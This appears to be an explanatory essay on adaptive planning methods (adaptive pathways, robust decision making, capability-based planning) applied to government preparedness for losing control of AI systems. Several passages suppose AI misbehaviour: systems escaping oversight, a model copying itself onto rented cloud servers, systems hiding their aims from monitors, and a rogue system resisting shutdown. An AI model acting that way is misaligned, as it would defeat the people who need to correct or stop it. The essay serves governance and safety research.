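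The airport's response depends on how far demand departs from the forecast. If demand grows 25% more slowly than expected, the airport delays or cancels investment. If it grows twice as fast as expected, the airport takes the extra business and acts to limit noise. If demand collapses or explodes, the prepared responses no longer fit, so the planners reassess the whole plan. Walker and his co-authors chose these numbers for illustration, so the example shows how to write an adaptive plan but is not evidence that one works.

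Reassessment is necessary because planners cannot write triggers for developments they have not imagined. It is also slow. A government whose triggers all concerned AI systems escaping human oversight might have to start planning again if humans were instead losing control through economic dependence on AI.

### Tipping points and sell-by dates

Dynamic adaptive planning protects one basic plan and gives little guidance on the order in which to take measures. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) combined it with a Dutch method for working out that order.

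The central concept in adaptive pathways is the adaptation tipping point, the set of conditions under which a measure no longer meets its objective. Nothing dramatic has to happen at that point. Suppose a dike meets the legal safety standard until the sea has risen by 50 centimetres. Its tipping point is 50 centimetres regardless of the climate forecast, but its sell-by date, when the sea reaches that level, does depend on the forecast. The dike lasts a century if the sea rises 5 millimetres a year, and fifty years if it rises 10 millimetres a year.

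People who disagree about the pace of change can therefore agree on what a measure can withstand. This makes the method attractive for AI, where people disagree so much about pace. Haasnoot and colleagues add that a measure's sell-by date only needs to be roughly right. It may be enough to know that the measure will last fifty years, give or take ten.

The method needs a measurable objective, however, and Haasnoot and colleagues found that policymakers sometimes prefer to keep their targets vague. A target such as "no more than one water shortage in ten years" defines a tipping point. To get one from "keep AI under human control", planners would have to specify what people must still be able to do, such as shut down any system within a day.

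### Reading a pathway map

A pathway map looks like a metro map. Each measure is a horizontal line, and time runs from left to right. A line ends at a terminal when the measure reaches its tipping point. Before that, planners can change to another line at a transfer station. Every route meets the minimum standard, but the routes differ in cost and side effects, which planners list on a scorecard beside the map.

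Haasnoot and colleagues tried the method on the Rhine delta in the Netherlands, concentrating on the IJsselmeer, a large lake fed by a branch of the Rhine called the IJssel. The lake supplies water to much of the country during droughts. They defined success as a century without floods, with water shortages no more than about once in ten years and no harm to nature. The milder of the two scenarios on their map has 1°C of warming, and the more severe one has 2°C by 2100 and 19% less summer rainfall.

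The table lists some of the measures they considered for water supply. Lake levels are relative to the Dutch reference level, which is close to average sea level.

| Measure | Sell-by date | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Send more Rhine water down the IJssel in droughts | 2040 | None or minor |
| Raise the lake to +0.1 m with existing infrastructure | 2050–2060 | None or minor |
| Use water more efficiently in the surrounding regions | 2050–2070 | Small |
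| Let the lake fall to −0.6 m in dry periods | 2060–2070 | Small |
| Raise the lake to +1.1 m in spring | After 2100 | Large |
| Switch to crops that tolerate salt or drought | After 2100 | Moderate |

One possible route starts with more efficient water use. When that is no longer enough, the planners raise the lake level to +0.1 metres. If they later need more water, they can either raise the level further or persuade farmers to change crops. Haasnoot and colleagues left out routes that made little sense, such as starting with the largest measures, which may never be necessary and will still be available later.

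People with different politics prefer different routes. Haasnoot and colleagues drew one for people who trust government to control the water, one for those who put nature and equality first, and one for those who rely on markets and technology. The routes partly overlapped, and all three groups could accept more efficient water use as a first step, leaving their disagreement until the routes diverged. This helps when a dispute might otherwise stop people from doing anything, though it doesn't resolve the dispute.

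The sell-by dates were rough. No model of the delta was fast enough to test the routes in many futures, so Haasnoot and colleagues relied on expert judgment and earlier model results, and assumed that the climate and society would change at a steady rate. They first estimated that the existing policy would last about thirty years, but newer model results suggested about fifty for the same target. An error of twenty years matters little when the first steps are cheap and useful either way, but it would matter much more if control over AI could be lost in two years.

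Haasnoot and colleagues called their study a first, tentative test. The Dutch Delta Programme included the case in its guide to adaptive planning, and flood planners on the Thames have used a similar approach.

### Lock-in and the price of an open option

Lock-in occurs when an early choice rules out later ones or makes them very expensive. The IJsselmeer drains into the Wadden Sea by gravity, which becomes harder as the sea rises. The Dutch could raise the lake's level with the sea and strengthen the dikes around it, or keep the lake at its present level and install very large pumps. The pumps would deal with the floods, but keeping the lake low would rule out raising it to store more water, which would remove several of the measures against drought.

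Planners can avoid lock-in, but doing so has drawbacks. In the Dutch case, the lake would not need a large rise before about 2080. To keep that option open, the government would have to control building around the lake much earlier, so that new homes did not stand in the way. When old sluices needed replacing, it could build new ones that also work at a higher water level. Landowners would lose some freedom, and taxpayers might pay for bigger sluices, for a measure the country may never use.

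Whether an option is worth keeping open depends partly on how likely the country is to need it. Planners using adaptive pathways don't have to put a number on that likelihood, but they still have to make some judgment about it because they cannot keep every option open. The emergency shutdown in the invented AI example involved the same kind of tradeoff.

Preparing for failure can make failure more likely. Dewar and colleagues compare this to meeting a wild animal. The right shaping action is to stand still and look fierce. Backing away is a hedge that gives you a head start if the animal attacks, but it may provoke the attack. They suggest that planners sometimes need to prepare such hedges in secret, or wait until the shaping action is clearly failing. Secrecy would be awkward for AI shutdown plans, because other countries and companies may need to see a plan before they trust it.

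### How early the trigger must be

Planners need to act before the tipping point because measures take time to put in place. After the flood of 1953, the Dutch began a programme of dams, barriers and stronger dikes that took about half a century to complete, according to ClimateChangePost. Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt*, therefore subtract the lead time from the timing of the tipping point to find the last moment when planners can decide on the next measure without a gap in protection. Lead time depends on what is already in place, since extending an existing measure is often quicker than replacing it.

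Warning time, which runs from the trigger to the danger level, must therefore be longer than lead time. How much warning a trigger gives depends on how the indicator grows. Suppose that it doubles every *d* months and that planners set the trigger at a fraction *f* of the danger level. The indicator then has to grow by a factor of 1/*f* to reach danger. After *W* months it has grown by a factor of 2^(*W*/*d*), so

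2^(*W*/*d*) = 1/*f*

and therefore

*W* = *d* × log₂(1/*f*)

The logarithm is the number of doublings left. A trigger at one quarter of the danger level leaves two. If the indicator doubles every seven months, that gives 14 months of warning, and a response that takes 12 months finishes in time. If it doubles every four months, the same trigger gives only 8 months, too few for the same response. The planners would have to lower the trigger to one eighth of the danger level to get 12 months, which still leaves no margin for delay.

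If an indicator instead rises steadily, taking 40 months to climb from zero to the danger level, a trigger set at one quarter of that level leaves 30 months to act.

| Trigger, as a share of the danger level | Warning if it doubles every 7 months | Warning if it doubles every 4 months | Warning if it rises steadily over 40 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 7 months | 4 months | 20 months |
| 1/4 | 14 months | 8 months | 30 months |
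| 1/8 | 21 months | 12 months | 35 months |
| 1/16 | 28 months | 16 months | 37.5 months |

People used to steady change can easily misread an indicator that doubles. Suppose one doubles every four months and has just reached one quarter of the danger level. It will reach danger in 8 months, which is too soon for a response that takes 12. Officials who assumed steady change would see that it had risen by one eighth of the danger level in the past four months, expect the remaining three quarters to take another 24 months, and think they had plenty of time to respond.

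Officials also lose some of the warning time before they start. If they measure the indicator every six months, it may have crossed the trigger almost six months before they find out. With a seven-month doubling time and a trigger at one quarter, a 12-month response has two months to spare, so one late reading could make the response fail. Planners also may not know the doubling time in advance. To be safe, they would have to set the trigger for the fastest growth they consider plausible, so they would act earlier than necessary if growth turned out to be slow.

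A low trigger helps only if people can measure the indicator reliably at that level. In the Rhine delta, peak river flows vary so much from year to year that a few decades of measurements may not reveal a trend. Sea level and land use are easier to track because they change gradually. *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies* proposes four criteria for choosing signposts: relevance, observability, completeness and parsimony. The last two conflict because planners want to cover every important way a plan could fail without watching more indicators than they need.

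In their 2018 paper, Haasnoot and colleagues distinguish signposts that track outside conditions, such as sea level, from those that track how well the plan is performing, such as flood damage. Outside conditions often give an earlier and clearer signal. Flood damage may convince more people, but by then the damage has happened. They suggest using both kinds, responding to weak signals with research and preparation, and carrying out the measure when the signal is strong. When the Delta Programme saw signs that the sea might rise faster than its scenarios assumed, it commissioned more research and left the plan unchanged. This is reasonable for a threat that develops over decades, but a year of extra research would use up the whole warning time in some of the cases above.

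### An invented pathway map for AI

Suppose a government could measure how far AI systems have outgrown human supervision, using an index on which 100 means that people can no longer restore control. No such index exists, and all the numbers here are illustrative. The government has four options. Present measures are mostly company safety policies and incident reports. Stronger oversight places inspectors in AI companies and lets them block unsafe work. Limits on AI-run research restrict how much AI systems may do to develop their successors. A halt stops the training and large-scale use of the most powerful systems.

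The government can change from present measures to stronger oversight, limits or a halt, and from any of these to a stricter one. The table shows when it would have to start preparing each measure to have it ready just as the previous one stopped being enough, if it used all four in order.

| Measure | Stops being enough at | Lead time | Start at, if the index doubles every 7 months | Start at, if it doubles every 4 months |
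|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present measures | 20 | Already in place | – | – |
| Stronger oversight | 40 | 12 months | 6 | 2.5 |
| Limits on AI-run research | 80 | 8 months | 18 | 10 |
| Halt, with preparation | No limit assumed | 4 months | 54 | 40 |
| Halt, without preparation | No limit assumed | 16 months | 16 | 5 |

If the index doubles every four months, the government has to start work on limits when the index reaches 10, although stronger oversight will not take effect until it reaches 20. The government therefore commits to the next measure before it can see whether the previous one works. Even if the index doubles every seven months, work on limits has to start at 18. Dutch water managers can learn from one measure for decades before they choose another, and that chance to learn is much of the appeal of an adaptive plan.

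Stronger oversight also brings little benefit for the effort on the faster path, because it takes 12 months to set up and is enough for only four, while the index climbs from 20 to 40. The government might do better to go straight to limits. It would have to start setting them up when the index reached 5, and they would be enough for eight months, until the index reached 80. But if the index stopped rising at 30, stronger oversight would have been enough, and the country would have given up some useful research needlessly.

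Without preparation, the government would have to start the halt at 5 on the faster path, when present measures still seemed to be working well. If it had already passed the legislation and tested the procedures, it could wait until 40, which would give it 12 more months to gather evidence.

Limits on AI-run research could slow the growth of the index, whereas a dike does not slow the rise of the sea. If the limits lengthened the index's doubling time from four months to seven, its rise from 20 to 80 would take 14 months instead of 8. Lead times could change too, and would probably get longer. As hospitals, banks and ministries came to depend more on AI, a halt that people could tolerate would take more time to arrange. The government would therefore have to revise its triggers regularly, even if the index grew as expected.

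The map should also include routes back to lighter measures. Haasnoot and colleagues use the term "opportunity tipping point" for conditions that make a new action worthwhile. For AI, one such condition might be a reliable way to supervise systems that people previously couldn't check. Companies would probably accept limits more readily if they knew under what conditions the limits would be lifted.

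None of this helps much if control is lost abruptly. If the index doubled every week, a measure with a lead time of 52 weeks would need a trigger 52 doublings below the danger level, which is less than a quadrillionth of that level and too small for anyone to detect. By the test Dewar and colleagues propose, any measure meant for an abrupt loss of control belongs in the near-term plan, before any warning sign appears.

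## How these methods have been applied to AI loss of control

Most work applying these methods to AI loss of control is still at the proposal stage. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full RDM model of the problem. The most developed study is a pilot from August 2026, in which four researchers rated by hand the capabilities governments would need in a set of imagined AI crises.

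### Proposals for simulating AI governance

A series of forum posts that grew out of a 2022 talk in Berlin recommended methods for decision making under deep uncertainty to AI governance researchers. The author favoured agent-based models, which simulate many actors who each follow their own rules. In a model of AI governance, the actors would include governments, AI companies, civil society groups and ordinary users. An analyst could tighten a regulation or suddenly increase AI capabilities in the model, and see the combined effect of the actors' reactions.

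The series also explained how a computer can search for new plans, whereas the Inland Empire and Colorado studies mostly tested plans that people had drawn up. The analyst samples thousands of futures and picks out a few very bad ones that differ from one another. For each one, an evolutionary algorithm tries many combinations of policy settings, keeps the best, mixes and alters them, and repeats. The analyst then tests the resulting plans in tens of thousands of other futures, because a plan designed for one bad future may do badly in others.

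The algorithm keeps every plan that is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other plan does at least as well on every measure and better on at least one, so it doesn't need a single overall score. Suppose plan A scores 80 for safety and 40 for AI's benefits, plan B scores 60 and 70, and plan C scores 55 and 65. The algorithm discards C because B scores higher on both measures. It keeps A and B, and people have to choose between them. One reader of the series objected that a combined score may be acceptable, because when people's values conflict, some of them will lose under any method. Keeping the measures separate at least lets people see who would lose what.

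The series outlined what a model might contain, including a version for existential risk, but did not include a working one. It left the ranges of the variables to whoever built the model. Its author also warned that officials may struggle with results that cover thousands of futures and several trade-offs.

A project proposal from 2026 took up the same idea. Its author had seen many AI scenarios and probability forecasts, but no exploratory computer modelling, and nothing detailed enough to tell an organisation which officials to approach with which draft policy. The proposal uses a crisis over Taiwan to show why a handful of scenarios is too few. It lists three possible Chinese actions, four possible outcomes for the island's chip factories, and three steps that the United States may or may not have taken to prepare. These make 96 combinations, not counting the ways European governments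 might react.

The proposed remedy is an open-source model that think tanks could adapt, perhaps with help from a consultancy. The author recognised that think tanks sharing a model may all make the same mistake at once. Signposts may also become visible only when the response is already due, if companies and governments keep the relevant facts secret for as long as they can. The proposal is mainly a plan for starting an organisation, and its author was unsure whether think tanks would have time for the method.

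Other papers use the ideas behind these methods without the computation. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues for using RDM to test AI companies' safety policies. Those policies already contain triggers, but each policy covers only one company's decisions and treats each hazard separately. In Mengesha's example, a model copies itself out of a company's computers but then fails to improve itself, and the policies contain no agreed response. Mengesha suggests a public registry of if-then plans. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes rules for public bodies that are meant to remain usable whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates, with triggers for tightening access or suspending a system. The framework mainly concerns governments' own use of AI, and Xavier did not test it.

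### An RDM study of automation

*Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025) is a full RDM study of automation and growth, published for RAND. It is probably the closest existing work to a model of loss of control. It appeared a year before the 2026 proposal, whose claim that nobody had done exploratory modelling of AI policy was therefore not quite right.

Sytsma built an economic model with two kinds of automation. Horizontal automation replaces human labour in new tasks, and vertical automation improves processes that machines already perform. The policy levers were incentives and disincentives for each kind, combined into 81 packages. The uncertainties included how fast automation spreads, how much it raises productivity, and how much different tasks depend on one another. Sytsma ran the packages through thousands of futures and compared them on income growth, inequality, regret and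 the share of futures in which each package achieved the desired result.

All the best packages included strong incentives for vertical automation, whatever the objective. The right policy on horizontal automation depended on how hard it is to automate new tasks and how quickly automation spreads without help. People who disagree about the future of AI can therefore adopt the vertical incentives together and watch those two conditions before settling the horizontal policy, which is the kind of result RDM is meant to produce.

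But a policy that does well on growth and inequality could still leave people unable to correct or stop AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues expect growth to look healthy while people lose influence, and that future would score well in a model that rates plans on growth. In their view, restraining horizontal automation would be attractive because the economy would still need human workers, a benefit that Sytsma's measures don't include.

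### A pilot of capability-based planning

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses a planning method from defence and does not rely on a simulation. Planners list many threats and work out what they would need to be able to do about each, rather than trying to identify the most likely one. Capabilities that are useful against many threats are good candidates for funding, even if nobody can say which threat will occur.

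The paper uses Britain's pandemic planning as an example of what can go wrong otherwise. Influenza topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a disease that people without symptoms could spread. The paper also criticises the British security risk assessment for leaving out emerging risks more than two years away and those with an estimated likelihood below one in 100,000 years. Such a system is poorly suited to risks whose likelihood experts cannot agree on.

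#### Choosing the scenarios

A scenario library can reflect the worries of the people who wrote it. The United States once used fifteen National Planning Scenarios to decide which emergency capabilities it needed, and twelve of them involved terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues tried to make their own choices visible. They set three yes-or-no questions in advance for each of four classes of threat. In each class, they then looked for a published scenario to fit each of the eight possible combinations of answers.

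| Threat class | First axis | Second axis | Third axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Concentrated or diffuse access to the AI | Tangible or intangible harm | Recursive self-improvement or none |
| Concentration of power | Intended or unintended | Legitimate or illegitimate use | AI acts alone or a human approves |
| AI and biology | Intended or unintended | Legitimate or illegitimate use | Concentrated or diffuse access |
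| AI and cyberattacks | Intended or unintended | Concentrated or diffuse access | AI acts alone or a human approves |

Four classes would give 32 scenarios if every combination had one. The paper puts its full matrix at 28 scenarios, but at 29 in one comparison, so some combinations apparently have none.

The axes for loss of control do not include pace. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, is related to pace, but it could take several years, and people could lose control within weeks without it. The researchers used each scenario's timescale in their ratings, but they did not deliberately collect fast and slow versions of the same crisis.

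Two other choices probably bias the library towards sudden disasters. Where possible, the researchers chose scenarios with a clear trigger event or tangible harm, which makes it easier to say when a government should step in. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, they kept the most severe. They also compared the library with five possible worlds described by the UK Government Office for Science, and the scenarios fitted "Take-off" better than "Slow Burn". A planner most worried about gradual economic dependence would have reason to ask for a different library.

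#### Rating the capabilities

A capability in the pilot is an action applied to a target, such as cutting off a deployed AI system. The researchers listed 65 of them. For each scenario, a rater first passes the capability through three yes-or-no gates:

- Applicable: does the scenario create a need for it?
- Deployable: could a competent government improvise it in time, without special preparation?
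- Necessary: would the response fail without it, because nothing realistic could replace it?

The rater then scores the action's effectiveness as negligible, partial or major, and its side effects as low, significant or severe. Low means the only downside is the money and effort spent. Severe means harm that lasts for years after the action ends, or that falls on people who were hardly at risk.

Timing affects the ratings, so raters break each scenario into a series of moments. In one of the paper's examples, an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. To rate the power to shut those computers down, the rater starts at the earliest moment and asks whether the need has arisen, whether a well-meaning government would know that it should act, and whether the action could reach its target. If any answer is no, the rater moves to the next moment. The capability could first be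 used at the first moment when all three answers are yes, and the rater scores its effectiveness from there. To decide whether the capability is deployable, the rater finds the last moment before delay makes the response less effective or more harmful, and asks whether a government could improvise the capability by then.

This resembles the comparison between warning time and lead time in adaptive pathways, but it gives only a yes-or-no answer. The ratings don't show whether a government would miss the deadline by a week or by three years, and a planner would need to know this before setting a trigger.

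#### Five decision rules

A government can apply any of five rules to the same ratings, depending on what it wants. Each rule counts the scenarios in which a capability meets certain conditions, so all five are forms of satisficing, including the "no-regret" rule, which does not calculate regret.

| Rule | When a capability counts in a scenario |
|---|---|
| No-regret | At least partly effective, with side effects less than severe |
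| Decisive-only | Major effect, with side effects less than severe |
| Do-no-harm | At least partly effective, with low side effects |
| Load-bearing | At least partly effective, and nothing can replace it |
| Worst-case | Same as load-bearing, but only in existential scenarios |

The choice of rule matters a lot for drastic measures. Suppose shutting down most large data centres would stop a rogue AI system but also cut off hospitals in countries the system had not threatened. The shutdown would fail the first three rules however well it worked, because its side effects would be severe, but it would count under the other two if nothing could replace it.

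#### What the pilot found

The researchers themselves rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. They present the results as illustrations of what the method could show and treat the rankings as tentative. A full matrix would need several judgments for each of the 1,820 pairs of capability and scenario (65 × 28), and they would want many experts to make those judgments. They also tried using language models as raters, but say that anyone relying on such ratings would first have to check them against expert judgment.

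Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries both ranked near the top under most of the rules. If that held in a full study, a government could start on those two capabilities without first deciding how cautious to be. Under the decisive-only rule, however, mobilising institutions fell to 4% of scenarios, because coordination helps in many crises but rarely ends one. Containing deployed AI systems rose to 32%, the highest figure under that rule.

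The agreement among the other rules is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rules overlap and their rankings will therefore tend to be similar. Any capability that passes do-no-harm in a scenario also passes no-regret there, and any that passes worst-case also passes load-bearing. The worst-case ranking is also based on only seven existential scenarios.

Loss-of-control scenarios were the most demanding. In at least one of them, 12 of the 13 rated capabilities were necessary at once. A response that depends on so many capabilities is fragile. If each of the 12 had a 90% chance of working, independently of the others, all of them would work only 28% of the time (0.9¹²). At 99% each, all of them would work 89% of the time. A government that raised one capability from poor to excellent would gain little if the others stayed weak.

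The highest count for any scenario, however, is twelve, and the definition of "necessary" raises that number. A capability qualifies if the response would fail without it or without other measures that depend on it, so capabilities used early in a chain of actions tend to qualify. But the researchers had not yet rated the remaining 52 capabilities, some of which may also be necessary. The counts also varied as much within each class of threat as between classes. Planners who use a single list of requirements for every loss-of-control scenario could therefore prepare badly for some of them.

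The pilot also estimated the gap between what the scenarios require and what a government could field without preparation. The estimated gap was 62% for loss of control, 57% for concentration of power, 38% for biology and 36% for cyberattacks. The paper does not specify whether these are shares of all capability-scenario pairs or only of the pairs in which the capability was needed. Under either reading, governments would have to prepare at least 62% of the needed responses to loss of control in advance. The order is plausible, since governments already have public health agencies and cybersecurity teams, and have nothing comparable for an AI system that resists shutdown. But no state has ever carried out most of these actions against an AI system, so the ratings are informed guesses, and nobody yet knows whether other experts would make the same ones.

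Four capabilities appeared to be needed for existential scenarios but not for global catastrophes: containing computing power, AI models, deployed systems and infrastructure. If this held, a government would have a short list of what insurance against the worst case has to include. But the result is shaky, because containing deployed systems counted in 32% of scenarios under the decisive-only rule. That is more than the seven existential scenarios, so it must be useful in some milder crises too. The researchers had not rated the severity of the cyber scenarios, which may explain the mismatch.

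#### The hidden weights

Mengesha and colleagues gave the scenarios no probabilities, but they acknowledge that the library then acts as a set of weights. In an invented example, a library has 32 scenarios, eight in each class. Capability A helps in all eight loss-of-control scenarios and two others, so it scores 10 of 32, or 31%. Capability B helps in eight scenarios, none involving loss of control, so it scores 25%. Removing four of the loss-of-control scenarios would reverse the ranking without any new evidence about the world, because A would fall to 6 of 28, or 21%, and B would rise to 8 of 28, or 29%.

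The Colorado study had the same difficulty when it averaged failure rates across four views of the river's future. Declaring the axes lets a critic see how the researchers built the library and recalculate with a different one, but it does not make the count neutral. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) argues that scenarios without estimates of likelihood and harm cannot support real trade-offs. The pilot partly supports this. It can show that a capability is widely useful, but a minister choosing between a containment team and a vaccine factory would also need to judge how much each threat matters.

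The pilot also sets no triggers. It covers what a government should be able to do, but not when to pay for abilities that may never be needed. The researchers chose this limit deliberately. They recommend revisiting the library at agreed signposts, but don't specify any. In adaptive pathways terms, the pilot lists possible measures and roughly indicates which ones need preparation. A pathway map would also need tipping points and lead times.

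One of its practical recommendations, which does not depend on the numbers, is that governments name a lead institution for each kind of AI crisis and check whether officials already have working contacts at AI companies, their suppliers and allied regulators. Both steps cost little and could shorten the time between a warning and a decision.

### Response planning at RAND

The pilot covers four classes of threat. Other researchers have focused on loss of control or on a few chosen scenarios. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of the US federal government, used three scenarios, including loss of control. That selection was reasonable for finding gaps in the government's abilities, but three scenarios cannot show whether a plan is robust.

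In October 2025, RAND published *The Case for AI Loss of Control Response Planning and an Outline to Get Started*, by Benjamin Boudreaux, Michael Vermeer, Kamaria Horton and Nidhi Kalra. In the terms of assumption-based planning, a response plan is a hedging action, and people can agree on one while disagreeing about when, or whether, they will need it. The outline takes up this part of the tradition. Mengesha and colleagues drew on the outline for their list of government actions, but they class it with work that studies one kind of threat in depth, so it does not supply the wide range of futures that RDM uses.

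Any response plan needs a rule for when to start. In another RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold at which an incident should set off an emergency response. They also found no agreement on which capabilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs are best. They recommend a shared definition, detection criteria, and regular exercises to test how companies would escalate a warning. Without a threshold, officials would have to agree during an incident that it was an emergency, which could delay the response.

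RAND has also been running exercises called "Day After AGI", in which participants act out a meeting of senior American security officials after a major development in AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Each scenario is both a national crisis and a signpost, so participants practise deciding what to do when a signpost appears. A table-top exercise can reveal confusion about who is in charge. But it covers one future at a time, and experienced people may decide faster in a game than when they have to answer to real companies and voters.

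The strategy closest in spirit to RDM is "AGI Rideout". In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should put avoiding strategic disaster first, whatever course AGI takes, and keep as many long-term options open as it can. They present this as an alternative to trying to win the race or restricting the pace of progress. RDM could test whether those aims are compatible. If control could be lost quickly, keeping options open might require some restriction on pace.

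### What a full model would need

An RDM model of loss of control would start from the same four lists as any other RDM study: uncertainties, levers, relationships and measures.

#### Uncertainties

The most important uncertainty is pace, *T*. The model would also vary how long people take to recognise a warning, *D*, and the lead time of each measure, *L*. Other uncertainties it would vary are how well AI systems can hide their aims, how far companies and countries follow one another's restrictions, and how quickly the economy comes to depend on AI. Forecasts would help set the ranges, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends using them to structure scenarios in this way.

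Even sampling one variable involves a difficult choice. Suppose analysts let the pace range from two weeks to twenty years. If they spread their runs evenly over that range, only about 5% will have a pace of less than a year. If they instead give each doubling an equal share, with as many runs between two and four weeks as between five and ten years, about 52% will fall below a year.

The earlier example assumed three months to recognise a warning and eighteen months to pass and enforce a law. The table shows how often that response would come in time, both with those delays and with preparation that cuts the eighteen months to three. The only test is whether *D* + *L* < *T*.

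| Response | In time, if runs are spread evenly | In time, if each doubling gets an equal share |
|---|---|---|
| Without preparation (21 months in all) | 91% | 39% |
| With preparation (6 months in all) | 98% | 59% |

Preparation looks like a small improvement to a plan that nearly always works when the runs are spread evenly. If each doubling gets an equal share of the runs, the unprepared plan usually fails and preparation helps about three times as much. Neither set of percentages is a forecast. RDM analysts would pay more attention to the limits at which the plan fails, which are the same in both columns. The unprepared plan fails whenever the pace is 21 months or less, and preparation lowers that limit to six months. A planner can use these limits without deciding how likely each pace is.

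#### Levers

Some levers are easier to model than others. Stix and colleagues focus on factors outside the AI system: where people deploy it, which tools and resources it can use, and what it has permission to do. They do so because researchers understand too little about the system's capabilities and inclinations. A government or company can change these external factors directly, and an analyst can represent them as settings, such as whether a system may approve payments or alter its own monitoring. Voluntary pledges would be harder to represent because their effect depends on whether companies keep them.

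The model would also need levers that take effect at different times. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* recommends immediate investment to restrict what an AI system could attack, in case recovery proves impossible. A plan would have to include that investment from the first year. A shutdown could wait for a trigger, as long as the model included the time and money needed to prepare it.

#### Relationships

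Building a model is probably the hardest part of applying these methods to AI loss of control. Water agencies already had models of how rain becomes river flow, and Sytsma could draw on economists' long experience modelling growth. No accepted model connects AI capabilities, human supervision and government decisions. Analysts would have to represent at least how capabilities grow, what monitors can detect, how officials respond, and how each affects the others.

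A single model would be unwise, because people disagree about how control would be lost as well as about the numbers. Self-improvement, concealment and economic drift need different equations. In a self-improvement model, the speed at which AI systems accelerate research might matter most. A concealment model would need to allow for monitoring that wrongly shows no problem. A drift model might need the many separate actors that the forum series recommended, because drift can happen without any one person or system intending it.

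Analysts also have no record of past losses of control against which to check the whole model. They could check parts of it against evidence such as how long legislatures have taken to pass emergency laws, or how often monitors catch misbehaviour that researchers have planted in tests. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson and Raman, 2026), which followed a workshop with 22 experts, lists validation among the field's unsolved problems, along with the structure of models, their scope and how to combine different kinds of evidence. The paper deals mainly with quantitative risk models, which estimate how likely harm is. An exploratory model does not have to get the likelihood right, but if it leaves out an important relationship, running it more times will not reveal the failures that relationship causes.

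#### Measures

The definition of loss of control suggests measuring both whether people can still correct or stop AI systems and how much they would have to sacrifice to do so. Modelers should report the two measures separately, because averaging them could make a recovery that requires large sacrifices in many futures look the same as a permanent loss of control in a few.

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) treats gradual loss of control more exactly, using social choice theory, the mathematical study of group decisions, to follow who has the power to decide. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a matter together, and minimal if losing any one member would end that power. The paper proposes tracking the size and membership of minimal coalitions and the distribution of decisive power.

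In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. The table shows what happens as AI systems take over seats.

| Seats held by AI | Coalitions of humans only | Mixed coalitions | Coalitions of AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

On a five-member committee that decides by majority, any of ten three-person groups can carry a vote without AI. Replacing one person with an AI removes six of those groups. With two AI members, the humans can still decide alone, but only if all three agree. With three, the AI members can decide without any human. Most people would notice the change at the third seat, although much of the loss of human control came with the first. A signpost that tracks these groups could therefore give an earlier warning than one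 triggered by an AI majority.

The measure can fail to detect loss of control, because five human members who approve whatever an AI adviser recommends would still count as ten human coalitions. Moon and Boudreaux recognise a version of this problem and treat agenda control as a separate way to lose agency, in which AI systems shape the options people consider. An RDM model would also need to include agenda control, perhaps by recording how often people reject an AI system's proposals.

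A first model could be small, with a few plans, a dozen uncertainties and a simple version of each mechanism, and still show which assumptions make an adaptive plan fail. Modelers should run every plan through all the mechanisms, because even ten thousand runs of a self-improvement model would not show how a plan performs under economic drift.

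## The case for planning from one detailed scenario

Planners who lack such a model can instead write out one future in detail, month by month, and check whether a plan would work in it. A concrete account also gives other people something to correct. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a small American research group, published in April 2025. It follows a fictional AI company, OpenBrain, until its systems surpass people at every intellectual task, and then describes the consequences. Its main authors were Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the group. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that many people talked about an AI takeover but hardly anyone had worked out how one would unfold.

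### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) turns this idea into a test for policies. It recommends that anyone who proposes a policy try to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether every company and government is doing what best serves its own interests. The project thinks many proposals fail this test.

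One of its examples is legal liability, which would make AI companies pay for the harm their systems cause. Suppose it is 2027. OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, makes its research go fifty times faster, but the company doesn't know whether Agent-4 shares its aims. A Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind. OpenBrain may lose control of Agent-4 if it keeps using it, but shutting it down would mean giving up the lead. A liability law might have prevented some risky product launches earlier. But it is hard to continue the scenario so that the law settles this choice, because executives who think they are about to win or lose a race for world power probably won't worry much about lawsuits.

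Supporters of liability can answer that they mainly worry about criminals misusing AI, in which case the courts would still be there to make companies pay. They can also say that liability is one part of a larger package. The project accepts both answers, but it asks people who give the second to describe a future in which liability matters and to say how likely that future is. The exercise therefore shows only that liability does little in a close race between companies that can't vouch for their own systems, not that it is a bad policy.

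The project's writers found a gap in their own plans in the same way. In a later scenario, they wanted the United States and China to pause AI development before AI could outperform human programmers. They realised that neither country could check whether the other had paused, because much of the necessary technology did not exist, so they went back and added a crash programme to develop it. In adaptive pathways terms, they had found a measure with a longer lead time than they had allowed for. A pathway map would show this problem only if somebody had already thought of verification technology.

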